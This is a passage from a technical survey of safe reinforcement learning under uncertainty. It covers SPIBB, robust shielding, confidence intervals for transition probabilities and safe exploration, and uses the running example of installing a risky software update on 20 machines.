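Uncertainty in a part of the system that a change doesn't affect can still cause the change to be rejected. In their example, the new policy makes a known improvement in one state and does the same thing as the baseline in another, where the probabilities are uncertain. If the uncertain state turns out well, the new policy earns 11 and the baseline 10. If it turns out badly, they earn −9 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but the usual safety test compares its worst result, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the change.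 The baseline would fail the same test against itself, since its worst result, −10, is below its best.

Petrik and colleagues avoid this by comparing the new policy with the baseline under the same probabilities and requiring it to be at least as good under every candidate in the uncertainty set. The agent can choose between the two policies state by state, using the new one where the data are good and the baseline elsewhere. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Their faster approximation assumes that the transition probabilities for the baseline's actions are known exactly.

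### SPIBB and the ban on changing a policy

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that this assumption is very restrictive. If the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, the assumption amounts to trusting the data completely. Their method, SPIBB, uses a simpler rule. An update here changes a policy's probability of taking one action in one state. SPIBB counts how often each state and action occur together in the records. Wherever the count is below a threshold, written N∧, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to whichever of the other actions has the best estimated result.

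For example, suppose that when a machine runs slowly, the baseline restarts it 70% of the time, waits 28% of the time and clears its cache 2% of the time. In 1,000 records, there are 700 restarts, 280 waits and 20 cache clearings. With a threshold of 100, SPIBB must keep clearing the cache exactly 2% of the time, whether all 20 attempts went well or all went badly. It can give the other 98% to either restarting or waiting. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a poorly known action but not raise it. This variant has no safety proof, but it was safer than the original in their experiments.

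If the operator keeps adding new records, the cache entry can eventually unfreeze, because the new policy still clears the cache occasionally and the count passes the threshold after enough records. But if the baseline never installs the update, the count is zero and SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of zero. Later records then contain no installations either, so the update stays banned, just as an unknown update does under the shield.

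The two guarantees differ, though. SPIBB guarantees, with high probability over the data, that the new policy's expected reward is at most a chosen amount below the baseline's. It limits the chance of entering a trap only through the effect on expected reward, and it assumes that the baseline is acceptable.

### How large the threshold has to be

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange SPIBB's guarantee to show how many records of a state and action justify changing that entry:

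N∧ = 32·V² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) × ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ)

V is the largest absolute value the total reward can take, ζ is the loss the operator will accept compared with the baseline, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Halving the accepted loss quadruples the threshold, and so does raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95.

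The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, |S|, because it contains the term 2^|S| inside a logarithm. To limit the total error in the estimated probabilities, the proof has to cover every possible group of next states, and |S| states form 2^|S| groups. The logarithm of that number is |S| × ln 2.

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this growth by treating an action with many possible results as a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did it lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2?" The threshold then grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The chain appears only in the proof, so SPIBB itself doesn't change.

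For a model with 100 states, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, and ζ and δ both 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million records for each state and action. The paper's tighter bounds still require more than 10 million, which the paper calls infeasible in practice.

The 20 machines have 3.5 billion states and 41 actions, which are installing the update on each machine, rolling it back on each machine, and waiting. With the same settings, the original formula gives about 3 quadrillion records per state and action. Because each action has at most two results, the improved formula gives about 38 million. Records are also counted separately for each state, so installing the update on machine 7 has one threshold when machine 8 is old and another when machine 8 is already updated.

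Users therefore pick a much smaller threshold by trial and error, but the theorem's guarantee is then very weak. For a model with 25 states and a threshold of 100, its bound on the new policy's loss is more than 50 units of reward, when the largest possible loss is 2. The case for using SPIBB at such thresholds is experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for each test problem, and SPIBB did better than the alternatives both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. One alternative was a robust method whose safety test failed every time, so a user who followed the test would never have changed the policy.

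*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) argues that SPIBB's all-or-nothing rule is too conservative. Its method, Soft-SPIBB, gives each state an error budget ε. Changing an action's probability uses up an amount of the budget equal to the size of the change times the action's estimated error. Suppose ε is 0.11, two well-known actions have an error of 0.1 each, and a poorly known action has an error of 1. The new policy can shift up to 55 percentage points of probability between the well-known actions, but only 10 from one of them to the poorly known one.

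Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in experiments, both on average and in safety. It helps with actions that are rare in the records, but it still bans untried actions because its error formula divides by the number of records. The error for an untried action is therefore infinite, and the allowed change is zero. Wienhöft and colleagues add that Soft-SPIBB's theoretical guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

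### When the ban does not follow

The ban lasts only if the damage is permanent, the highest possible p_i exceeds the remaining risk budget, and installing the update on machine i is the only way to learn about p_i.

If mistakes are reversible, an agent can plan for the worst case and still explore. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, one leading to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward. The agent doesn't know which is which, but unlike in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, it always returns to the start. A policy that ignores its own history can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability each time, which guarantees half the maximum reward. A policy that tries one action at random and then sticks with whichever one gives the reward misses at most the first reward. With γ = 0.95, it guarantees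 95% of the maximum, so the worst-case assumption does almost no harm here.

Being able to repair the damage doesn't lift the ban unless the robust Bellman operator also treats the damage as reversible. The operator sets β to 1 in every damaged state, even if a technician could repair the machine the next day, so the ban remains if a repairable breakage counts as damage.

Falling back on a safe policy can help when danger builds up over several steps. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent has a policy already known to be safe and a limit on total cost. Before each action, it adds the cost so far, the cost of the action, and the worst-case cost of following the safe policy from then on. If the total is within the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the safe policy for the rest of the run. The agent can therefore try an unfamiliar action if the safe policy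 could still recover from it. This doesn't help with an update that may break a machine in one step, because the safe policy couldn't recover from the damage.

Prior knowledge allows a possibly unsafe update if it puts the upper end of the interval below the remaining budget. With a budget of 0.05, an upper bound of 0.04 is enough for one machine, but not after the operator has used 0.02. Believing that p_7 is probably small does not help, because the adversary can still pick any value that the operator has not ruled out.

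Evidence from elsewhere can supply such a bound. In the experiments in *Robust Shielding*, the agent samples from a simulator. A spare machine or another operator's records could also provide the evidence, if the results carry over to machine 7.

The ban also depends on there being a safe alternative. If machine 7 has a failing disk and might break even without the update, waiting has an unknown risk too. Brorholt and Galesloot describe a fallback for states where no action is safe enough. The shield then allows every action whose computed safety is within a small margin of the best one. If the operator knows nothing about any of the risks, every action has the same worst-case risk of 1, so the shield allows them all.

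### The case for accepting the ban

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, argue for worst-case planning when designers cannot list everything that might go wrong. Their idealised agent keeps a set of models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across them. They prove that, if its class of models meets a certain assumption, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing "unprecedented events" with probability at least 1 − δ. The designers don't have to specify these events, whereas a shield protects only against states that someone has marked as damaged.

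Cohen and Hutter accept that pessimism discourages exploration, so they let their agent hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The mentor's actions can provide evidence that a pessimistic agent would not collect by itself, but the mentor must then decide whether to take the risk. If no mentor is willing to install the update on machine 7, the agent learns nothing about it.

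Slow feedback strengthens the case for caution. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's result may not be clear for several years. They also mention software that runs on many separate devices and cannot be patched quickly. A bad update in such a system can do harm for a long time before anyone can reverse it.

Banning an update sacrifices the most expected output when the update is probably harmless. Suppose the operator is 99% sure that the update never breaks machine 7 and 1% sure that it always does, and that a working update makes the machine 10% more productive. Installing it raises the machine's expected output by 8.9%, but the worst-case risk is 1, so the shield bans it. Many operators would take that chance with one machine out of 20. If the same update went to a shared server and could destroy all 20 machines, the expected gain would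 still be 8.9%, but the operator would be accepting a 1% chance of losing them all.

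## Can data lift the ban, and how quickly?

Records of what the update does, from a simulator or an old log, can lift the ban on updating machine 7 by lowering the upper end of the interval for p_7. The number of records needed depends partly on the statistics and partly on what the agent may assume about outcomes nobody has seen.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose k of n recorded installations broke the machine. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* turns such counts into a Clopper–Pearson interval for p. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer breakages would occur with probability τ/2, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would occur with probability τ/2. The interval misses the true p with probability at most τ.

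The table shows how the worst case becomes less severe, assuming that τ is 0.05 and that about 0.2% of installations in a simulator break a machine. The last column also assumes that each of the 20 machines has its own record with these counts.

| Simulated installations | Breakages | Interval for p | Updates that fit a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 0.036 | 1 |
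| 1,000 | 2 | 0.0002 to 0.0072 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.0012 to 0.0031 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.0017 to 0.0023 | all 20 |

An operator who knew that p was exactly 0.002 could update all 20 machines at once. The first few thousand records therefore remove most of the caution, and later records remove the rest slowly.

Other methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but cruder. By this inequality, the probability that the observed fraction of breakages differs from p by more than η is at most 2·exp(−2nη²). Setting this bound equal to τ gives η = √(ln(2/τ) / (2n)), and the interval extends η on either side of the observed fraction.

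Hoeffding's η depends only on n and τ, so it has to be wide enough for the hardest case, p = 0.5. After 500 breakages in 1,000 trials, the two formulas give similar results, about ±0.03 for Clopper–Pearson and ±0.04 for Hoeffding. For rare breakages they are far apart. With no breakages, Clopper–Pearson brings the upper end below 0.01 after 368 trials, whereas Hoeffding needs 18,445. (The 299 trials quoted earlier were for an upper bound alone. A two-sided interval spends half its error probability on the lower end.)

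### Dividing the error among the transitions

A shield relies on all its intervals being correct. If 20 independent intervals each have a 5% chance of missing the true probability, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The methods therefore set a total error probability and divide it equally among the transitions. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most that total, whether or not the errors are independent.

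For 20 updates with two outcomes each, a total error probability of 5% leaves 0.125% for each of the 40 transitions. The number of trials without a breakage needed to bring the upper bound on the breakage probability below 0.01 then rises from 368 to 735. Reducing τ, the error probability allowed per interval, by a factor of 40 only roughly doubles the data needed because the required number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/τ.

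That calculation gives each machine a single p_i. The full model, with 3.5 billion states, gives p_i a separate value for every combination of the other machines' conditions, which makes about 46 billion uncertain transitions. Dividing the error among all of them raises the requirement to only about 2,800 trials, but the operator needs that many for each update in each state, or about 65 trillion in total. In nearly all of these trials, some other machine would already be broken.

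The risk budget does not include the chance that at least one interval is wrong. If that chance and the budget are both 5%, the overall chance of damage can reach 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9.8%. The first term covers the case where an interval is wrong, and the second covers the case where all the intervals are right but the agent is unlucky.

### Why counts never rule out a breakage

The upper end never reaches zero, no matter how many installations succeed. If the operator doesn't know the transition graph, this applies to every action, including rolling back and waiting, since either might break the machine. With no data, every action then has a worst-case risk of 1, so no plan satisfies the budget.

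One solution is to assume the agent knows the graph. If the graph has no arrow from "updated" to "broken", the agent needs no data to know that rollbacks are safe. The update is still banned at first, because the graph includes its arrow to "broken".

Another solution is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that exists. The agent adds up the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes it has seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any unseen outcome would have a probability below p_min, so the agent concludes that no unseen outcome exists. If p_min is 0.01, the sum exceeds 0.99 after 368 successes, and the computed risk drops from about 0.01 to zero.

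| Assumption | Computed risk with no data | Computed risk after 368 successes of each action |
|---|---|---|
| None | rollback 1, update 1 | rollback 0.01, update 0.01 |
| Known graph, with an arrow from "old" to "broken" | rollback 0, update 1 | rollback 0, update 0.01 |
| Every possible transition has probability at least 0.01 | rollback 1, update 1 | rollback 0, update 0 |
| Every possible transition has probability at least 0.001 | rollback 1, update 1 | rollback 0.01, update 0.01 |

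In the last row, the risk falls to zero only after 3,688 successes. Of the assumptions here, only the minimum probability makes it possible to satisfy a risk budget of zero with data.

It is also the easiest to get wrong when a failure is rare. Suppose the operator assumes a minimum probability of 0.01, but the update breaks a machine with probability 0.005. The operator has a 16% chance of seeing 368 successes in a row, and would then treat the update as perfectly safe. Installing it on 20 machines with that risk would have a 9.5% chance of breaking at least one.

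Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, call a system with a known minimum transition probability a "black box". They consider knowing this minimum a fairly light assumption in many settings. In models of chemical reactions, for example, the reaction rates usually have known bounds. For a software update, it is harder to justify a minimum that rules out a one-in-a-million fault.

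In the "grey box" setting, the agent also knows how many outcomes each action has, but not which ones. If the operator knows that the update has only one possible outcome, a single success proves it safe. If it has two, the operator has to see the second to identify it, which in this case means breaking the machine.

### What Robust Shielding guarantees

*Robust Shielding* first samples every action in every state of a simulator to obtain the intervals. It then computes the worst-case risks with the robust Bellman operator and trains an agent under the resulting shield.

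Its soundness theorem guarantees that any policy that obeys the shield keeps the chance of a violation within the risk budget and never runs out of permitted actions, for all the probabilities in the uncertainty set. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the guarantee also holds for the real system, so it has the same confidence as the intervals.

The optimality theorem guarantees that, for any policy that is safe under the whole uncertainty set, some policy that obeys the shield earns the same reward, provided that the shield uses the exact worst-case risks β. With approximate values, the loss is at most a fraction e / (e + m) of the largest possible loss, where e is the largest error in β and m is the part of the budget left over at the start. If e is 0.001 and m is 0.04, the fraction is about 2.4%. When the shield merges states that differ only in ways irrelevant to safety,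 the theorem also requires that the merged history determine the full history.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a shield for probabilistic safety can't be both safe and maximally permissive. Here the agent also chooses how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states, and whether a safe policy is allowed may depend on that choice.

A shield can also be optimal and still forbid updating machine 7, because if p_7 may be anywhere from 0 to 1, no policy that updates the machine is safe for every possible value. A further theorem bounds the shield's loss relative to the best safe policy on the real system. Apart from the error in β, this loss is at most ηH / (κ + ηH) times the largest possible loss. Here η is the largest error in the transition probabilities, H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the system either fails or settles where it is safe, and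 κ is the safety margin that remains in the worst case.

For example, with H = 20 and κ = 0.04, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 83% of the maximum, which is a very weak guarantee. An error of 0.0001 reduces this to about 5%, but requires about 37,000 installations of each update without a breakage. A user who has no better value for H has to use the general formula, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

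### How reward recovered in the experiments

*Robust Shielding* compares four shields on six small problems:

- one that knows the true probabilities,
- one that takes the observed frequencies as the true probabilities,
- a robust one that knows the graph,
- a robust one that knows only a minimum probability.

The problems include controlling a data buffer for media streaming, crossing a 15-by-15 grid that contains bombs, and playing a Pacman game in which the shield tracks only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, not the coins. The shields that learned the probabilities used between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples for each action in each state. The robust shields had an overall confidence of 95%.

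With few samples, the robust shields were much safer than required and earned less reward. In a version of Pacman where moves sometimes slip, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. As the samples increased, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield that knew the true probabilities, and they stayed within the safety limit.

The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, because rare failures may not appear in the data. If an update breaks a machine 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance of seeing no breakage in 100 trials, and this shield would then compute a risk of zero.

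The experiments are a weak test of safety under strict limits. Four of the six problems allow a violation in up to half of all runs. Pacman allows 5%, but each evaluation used only 15 runs, and even if all 15 were safe, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Support for the robust shields at strict limits therefore comes from the proof.

The proof covers training and use under the shield, but not the sampling done beforehand. On the bomb grid, 20,000 samples for each of 5 actions in each of 225 states would take 22.5 million simulated moves. Many of these would be towards bombs, which would not be safe outside a simulator.

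### Shielding with old records

An operator without a simulator may still have logs. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from a fixed set of records, a known transition graph and a list of unsafe states. They compute Hoeffding intervals for the transition probabilities and allow an action only if, in the worst case within those intervals, the agent still has a probability above 1 − θ of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state.

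They combine this shield with SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy, including its dangerous actions, wherever records are scarce. The shielded version removes those actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. In their experiments, the shield guarantees with probability at least 90% that after every action it allows, the agent can keep the risk at or below θ. The guarantee requires each state to have such an action, and it ignores risks the agent has already taken, so it doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

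Galesloot and colleagues tested methods with and without the shield on four problems, running each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods generally reached similar rewards.

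The guarantee probably explains little of the early improvement. On a slippery 8-by-8 grid, where the threshold θ was 0.2, the shield would need about 120 records of a move without a fall before the Hoeffding interval allowed it to approve a move that could lead straight into a hole. In the Pacman maze, where θ was 0.01, it would need about 80,000 records for a move that could lead straight to a ghost. When no action passes, the shield falls back on the actions closest to the threshold. With few records, it must rely heavily on this fallback, on the known graph and on the list of unsafe states.

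More data also made the shielded baseline worse on some problems. As the intervals narrowed, more of the baseline's risky actions passed the fixed threshold θ. Galesloot and colleagues found it hard to choose a value that suited both small and large datasets.

The logs came from a policy that mixed a sensible rule with random actions. The random share was 50% in three problems and 95% in the fourth, where a boat drifts near a waterfall. Collecting such logs on a real river would have sent the boat over the waterfall many times, and the guarantee doesn't cover data collection. Safer logs would contain fewer risky actions, and if the old policy never installed the update, the ban remains, as it does under plain SPIBB.

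### Learning the probabilities while acting

Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to update the intervals as data arrive. The user can stop at any time and obtain the policy with the best worst-case performance given the data so far. The method assumes a known graph and, for tasks that involve reaching a target, learns only about transitions on the way there. It collects data by exploring optimistically, steering towards poorly known parts of the real system. The worst-case calculation applies to the policy it returns, not to the exploration.

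Their main formula starts with a prior interval and weights it as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. If new data contradict the current interval, the formula gives the prior less weight, so the interval can widen again. This makes the method suitable for systems that change.

The intervals have no finite-sample guarantee and can become too narrow. Suppose the prior interval is nearly 0 to 1 and has a weight of 10. After a batch of 1,000 trials, the interval is only about 0.01 wide. If the true probability is 0.5, chance alone typically moves the observed fraction by more than that, and the interval contains the true value only about 27% of the time. Suilen and colleagues therefore also offer Hoeffding intervals.

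Brorholt and Galesloot use these estimates for a shield that changes during training. The agent knows the graph but has no simulator that it can set to a chosen state. It collects data as it acts and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the method uses the weighted intervals, so it has no finite-sample guarantee.

Before the first recomputation, nearly every action looks too dangerous, and the shield mostly relies on its fallback rule. Even later, the agent takes a random action on 5% of its steps, chosen from all actions, including those the shield forbids. An operator with 41 actions who explored this way would try to install an update at random about once every 41 steps.

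The random actions are meant to let the agent try actions that the shield bans. When Brorholt and Galesloot limited them to what the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions after finding an acceptable route. That route was good enough on some problems, but on two others the agent missed better routes that the shield wrongly classified as dangerous.

The tests covered five problems, with 100 repetitions of each setup. The shield's target was a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. The final policies were unsafe in 0% to 4.5% of runs on four problems and in 8.3% on the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. On that problem the shield mostly used its fallback rule. The agent also kept to a route it had tried often, because the alternatives had wide intervals and so looked worse.

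How often the shield was updated changed the balance between reward and safety. In a problem where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes gave an average reward of −2.32 and no unsafe runs. Recomputing it every 2,000 episodes gave 12.92, with 8.2% of runs unsafe. A shield computed from the true probabilities gave 19.86, with 4.5% unsafe. The early shields apparently restricted the agent before it had collected enough data.

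The length of the shield's lookahead also mattered. In one problem, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let it take the more rewarding road, which was unsafe in 40.1% of runs. A shield with a 100-step lookahead made it take the safe road.

For most of the problems, Brorholt and Galesloot report about as many violations during training as with a shield that knew the probabilities. But each episode starts from the same state, whatever happened in the last one. The operator can't restart with 20 working machines after each breakage, so the first random installations would have permanent consequences.

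### Can a guarantee cover the first trials?

E4, a 2022 algorithm, protects the agent while it collects its first data. A state counts as "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough for accurate estimates. In unknown states, E4 assumes every step incurs the maximum cost and the transition probabilities are the worst in the uncertainty set.

Before entering an unknown region, the agent needs an "escape policy" that returns it to known states within a cost budget, even in this worst case. Inside the region, it repeatedly takes the action it has tried least. It leaves once the cost so far, the maximum cost of one more step and the worst-case cost of escaping after that step add up to the budget or more. With a budget of 10, a maximum cost of 1 per step and an escape that costs at most 4, it can explore for five steps before it must leave.

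With high probability, E4 keeps the expected total cost within the budget throughout, including during exploration. It also finds a nearly optimal policy, and the number of samples it needs to do so grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the number of visits needed for a state to count as known grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the visits per state by 16.

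E4 can do this because it assumes a finite diameter, which excludes traps. It also assumes that a worst-case escape exists, but there is no escape once the update has broken the machine. E4 can therefore make exploration safe where the agent can recover from damage, but it does not lift the ban on the update.

The other methods allow for dangerous actions whose effects are permanent, but they need someone or something else to try those actions first. Data can lift the ban quickly when a simulator is accurate and takes little compute to run, but not when the machine itself is the only source of data.

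### What does checking first cost?

Engineers who release software updates usually test them without calculating a worst case. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of such caution. Their simulated robot arm uses separate software modules to grasp, align and place objects. Each round introduces a new version of a module, which may be an improvement or contain a deliberate fault, such as requiring wider permissions or making it harder to recover from a failure.

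The experiment compared keeping the original modules, installing every new version immediately, and checking each version before installing it. The checks begin with the module's interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery functions. The version then runs in an isolated test environment, then in "shadow" mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but controls nothing. If it passes, the system activates it, monitors it and can roll it back.

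The results after six rounds, averaged over 15 runs, were:

| Strategy | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Always upgrade | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Check first | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

Always upgrading improved task success by 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading. Checking first improved it by only 1.9 points, about a quarter as much, although Qin and colleagues say that checking preserves most of the benefit and describe the 5.5-point reduction as modest. The reduction is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6 (p = 0.094). They estimate that resolving this uncertainty would take 25 to 30 runs.

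The safety difference is clearer (p = 0.003), although with no unsafe activations in 15 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 18% per run. In a separate test, the initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The isolated tests missed 40% of the detected faults, which shadow mode then found.

For the 20 machines, such checks could supply the first data without a calculated guarantee, and they would catch many faults that appear while the new software runs. They would be less useful against an update that breaks the machine during installation, because a shadow copy also has to be installed somewhere. Rollback can fail too. When Qin and colleagues disturbed the robot after an upgrade, such as by adding sensor noise or delaying its movements, about one rollback in five failed to restore a safe working state.

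## What must an agent know before it can explore unfamiliar parts safely?

An operator with no simulator, no logs and no spare machine can learn about the update only from the 20 machines. To judge an action without trying it, the operator needs a rule that links it to familiar actions, a safe policy to fall back on, or someone to ask. Two impossibility results show that an agent can guarantee little without any of these.

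### Why an agent may have to keep asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances across rounds. The agent never observes these chances.

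If the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe also falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that this holds even if the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe.

This holds even if the agent can reuse the mentor's answers in similar situations. Under the paper's "local generalization" assumption, using the mentor's answer from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them. This also holds if the agent knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

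The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a slight danger that is greatest in the middle of the section and disappears at its edges. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the safe action in another. An agent that asks fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of them.

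For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. With 10,000 sections, an average of one in 40,000 wrong actions causes a catastrophe. The agent has answers for at most 1,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each mistake would be so much less likely to cause a catastrophe that the agent would have an 88% chance of avoiding one. In the proof, the number of sections therefore grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

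The construction requires a mentor whose choices follow no overall pattern. If the mentor follows a simpler rule, an agent can learn that rule, and the result no longer applies.

### Why trying everything ends in destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that explore by themselves. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as it can from the situation it is in by then, so even a trapped agent can meet this standard.

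Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause any given event or lose access to it. Losing access means that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated", because an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself.

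To be asymptotically optimal in every possible environment, an agent must keep trying dangerous plans. Suppose it tries one nine times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some possible environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart without a tenth attempt, so in that other environment it would never get the maximal reward and would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to every later attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of destroying it.

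An agent that gives up this standard can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent that can earn 0.5 per step or try an action that pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step afterwards. At first the agent is 50% sure that the action will never pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never pay, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so it stops trying, although the action might still start to pay later.

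The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment, including one where installing a harmful update for the tenth time brings paradise. No real operator takes that possibility seriously. The theorem shows that no exploration method can be guaranteed safe in all these environments, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee that covers only some of them.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues name prior knowledge and outside help as two ways around such limits when errors can be permanent.

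### Using a limit on how fast results change

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* assumes that each action has a single result, which the agent doesn't know beforehand. The agent does know that if two states are a distance d apart, the same action leads to results at most L·d apart (a Lipschitz condition). A second constant limits how much the result changes when the action changes. SafeMDP makes a Lipschitz assumption about safety values instead of transitions.

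The agent starts in a safe set where it already knows how to move around. It adds a new state to the set if, for at least one action there, every result it hasn't ruled out leads back into the set.

The paper's example is a robot that jumps along a line, up to 12 units at a time. The ground is firm from −3 to 3, which is the starting safe set. Further out on either side, mud makes the jumps fall short, and from 9 outwards the robot can't move at all. Positions are spaced 0.2 apart, and L is 3.

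The robot knows that a jump of 3 to the left from position 3 lands on 0. Position 4 is one unit further out, so the same jump from there must land within 3 × 1 = 3 units of 0. Every position between −3 and 3 is safe, so position 4 joins the safe set before the robot has visited it. From position 5 the jump could land up to 6 units from 0, so position 5 cannot join the safe set yet.

The larger set contains more safe landing places, so repeating the check adds 4.2 and then 4.4. After that, the robot needs new data, so it goes to position 4 and jumps 4 to the left. This is safe because the same jump from 3 lands on −1, so from 4 it must land between −4 and 2. The robot lands on 0.67. From position 5, the same jump must then land between −2.33 and 3.67, so the robot can add position 5 to the set.

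With the right L, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than just high probability. Setting L too high slows the expansion, but setting it too low can make the check accept unsafe positions. With L = 1, it would add every position on the line before the robot's first jump, including those beyond 9 where the robot would be stuck forever.

Even with the right L, exploration can take a long time. In a second test, on hilly ground, none of the methods reached the largest possible safe set within 600 actions. The agent also has to explore the entire edge of the safe set, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

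This method could help the operator of machine 7 with a setting that can be changed in small steps. But the update replaces the old software in a single step, and the operator has no measure of distance between the two versions that limits how differently they can behave.

### Learning smooth dynamics in a single run

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, allow for random disturbances of limited size. Their agent models the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes and never has to restart. They make four assumptions:

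- A known number limits how complicated the dynamics can be, given a chosen measure of similarity between states and actions.
- Nearby states lead to nearby results, and the model's uncertainty also changes gradually.
- The agent starts in a safe set. It knows how to stay there, and it can move between any two states in the set under all the dynamics it considers possible.
- The information that new measurements can add grows slowly enough for the uncertainty to shrink, which holds for commonly used models.

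In each round, the agent plans a path that stays within the limits and returns to the safe set under every model consistent with its data. Under at least one of those models, the path must also pass through a point where the agent is very uncertain. The agent may miss this point because it doesn't know the true dynamics. But a large enough miss means that model was inaccurate somewhere along the path, so the agent collects a useful measurement either way.

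Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays within the limits throughout. After a finite number of rounds, it also knows the dynamics to a chosen tolerance everywhere its safe plans can reach. Noise sets a minimum for the tolerance. Halving the tolerance for individual measurements at least quadruples the bound on the number of rounds.

Small errors can add up over a long plan. Suppose the model error and noise together are at most 0.01 per step. If differences between states grow by at most 10% per step, the real path can be 0.16 away from the plan after ten steps. If the differences can double at each step, the gap can exceed 10 after ten steps, and the agent can justify only short excursions from the safe set.

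The guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. SafeMDP similarly leaves out a safe plain if the agent can't safely cross the ravine in front of it.

Learning all the reachable dynamics can also waste time. A second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the reward it can safely guarantee is close to the highest reward that still seems possible. In simulations of a racing car and of a drone following a heart-shaped path, its total shortfall relative to a controller given the true dynamics was about a tenth of the alternatives' shortfall. One of those alternatives finished exploring before it pursued the task.

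### Where the expansion stops

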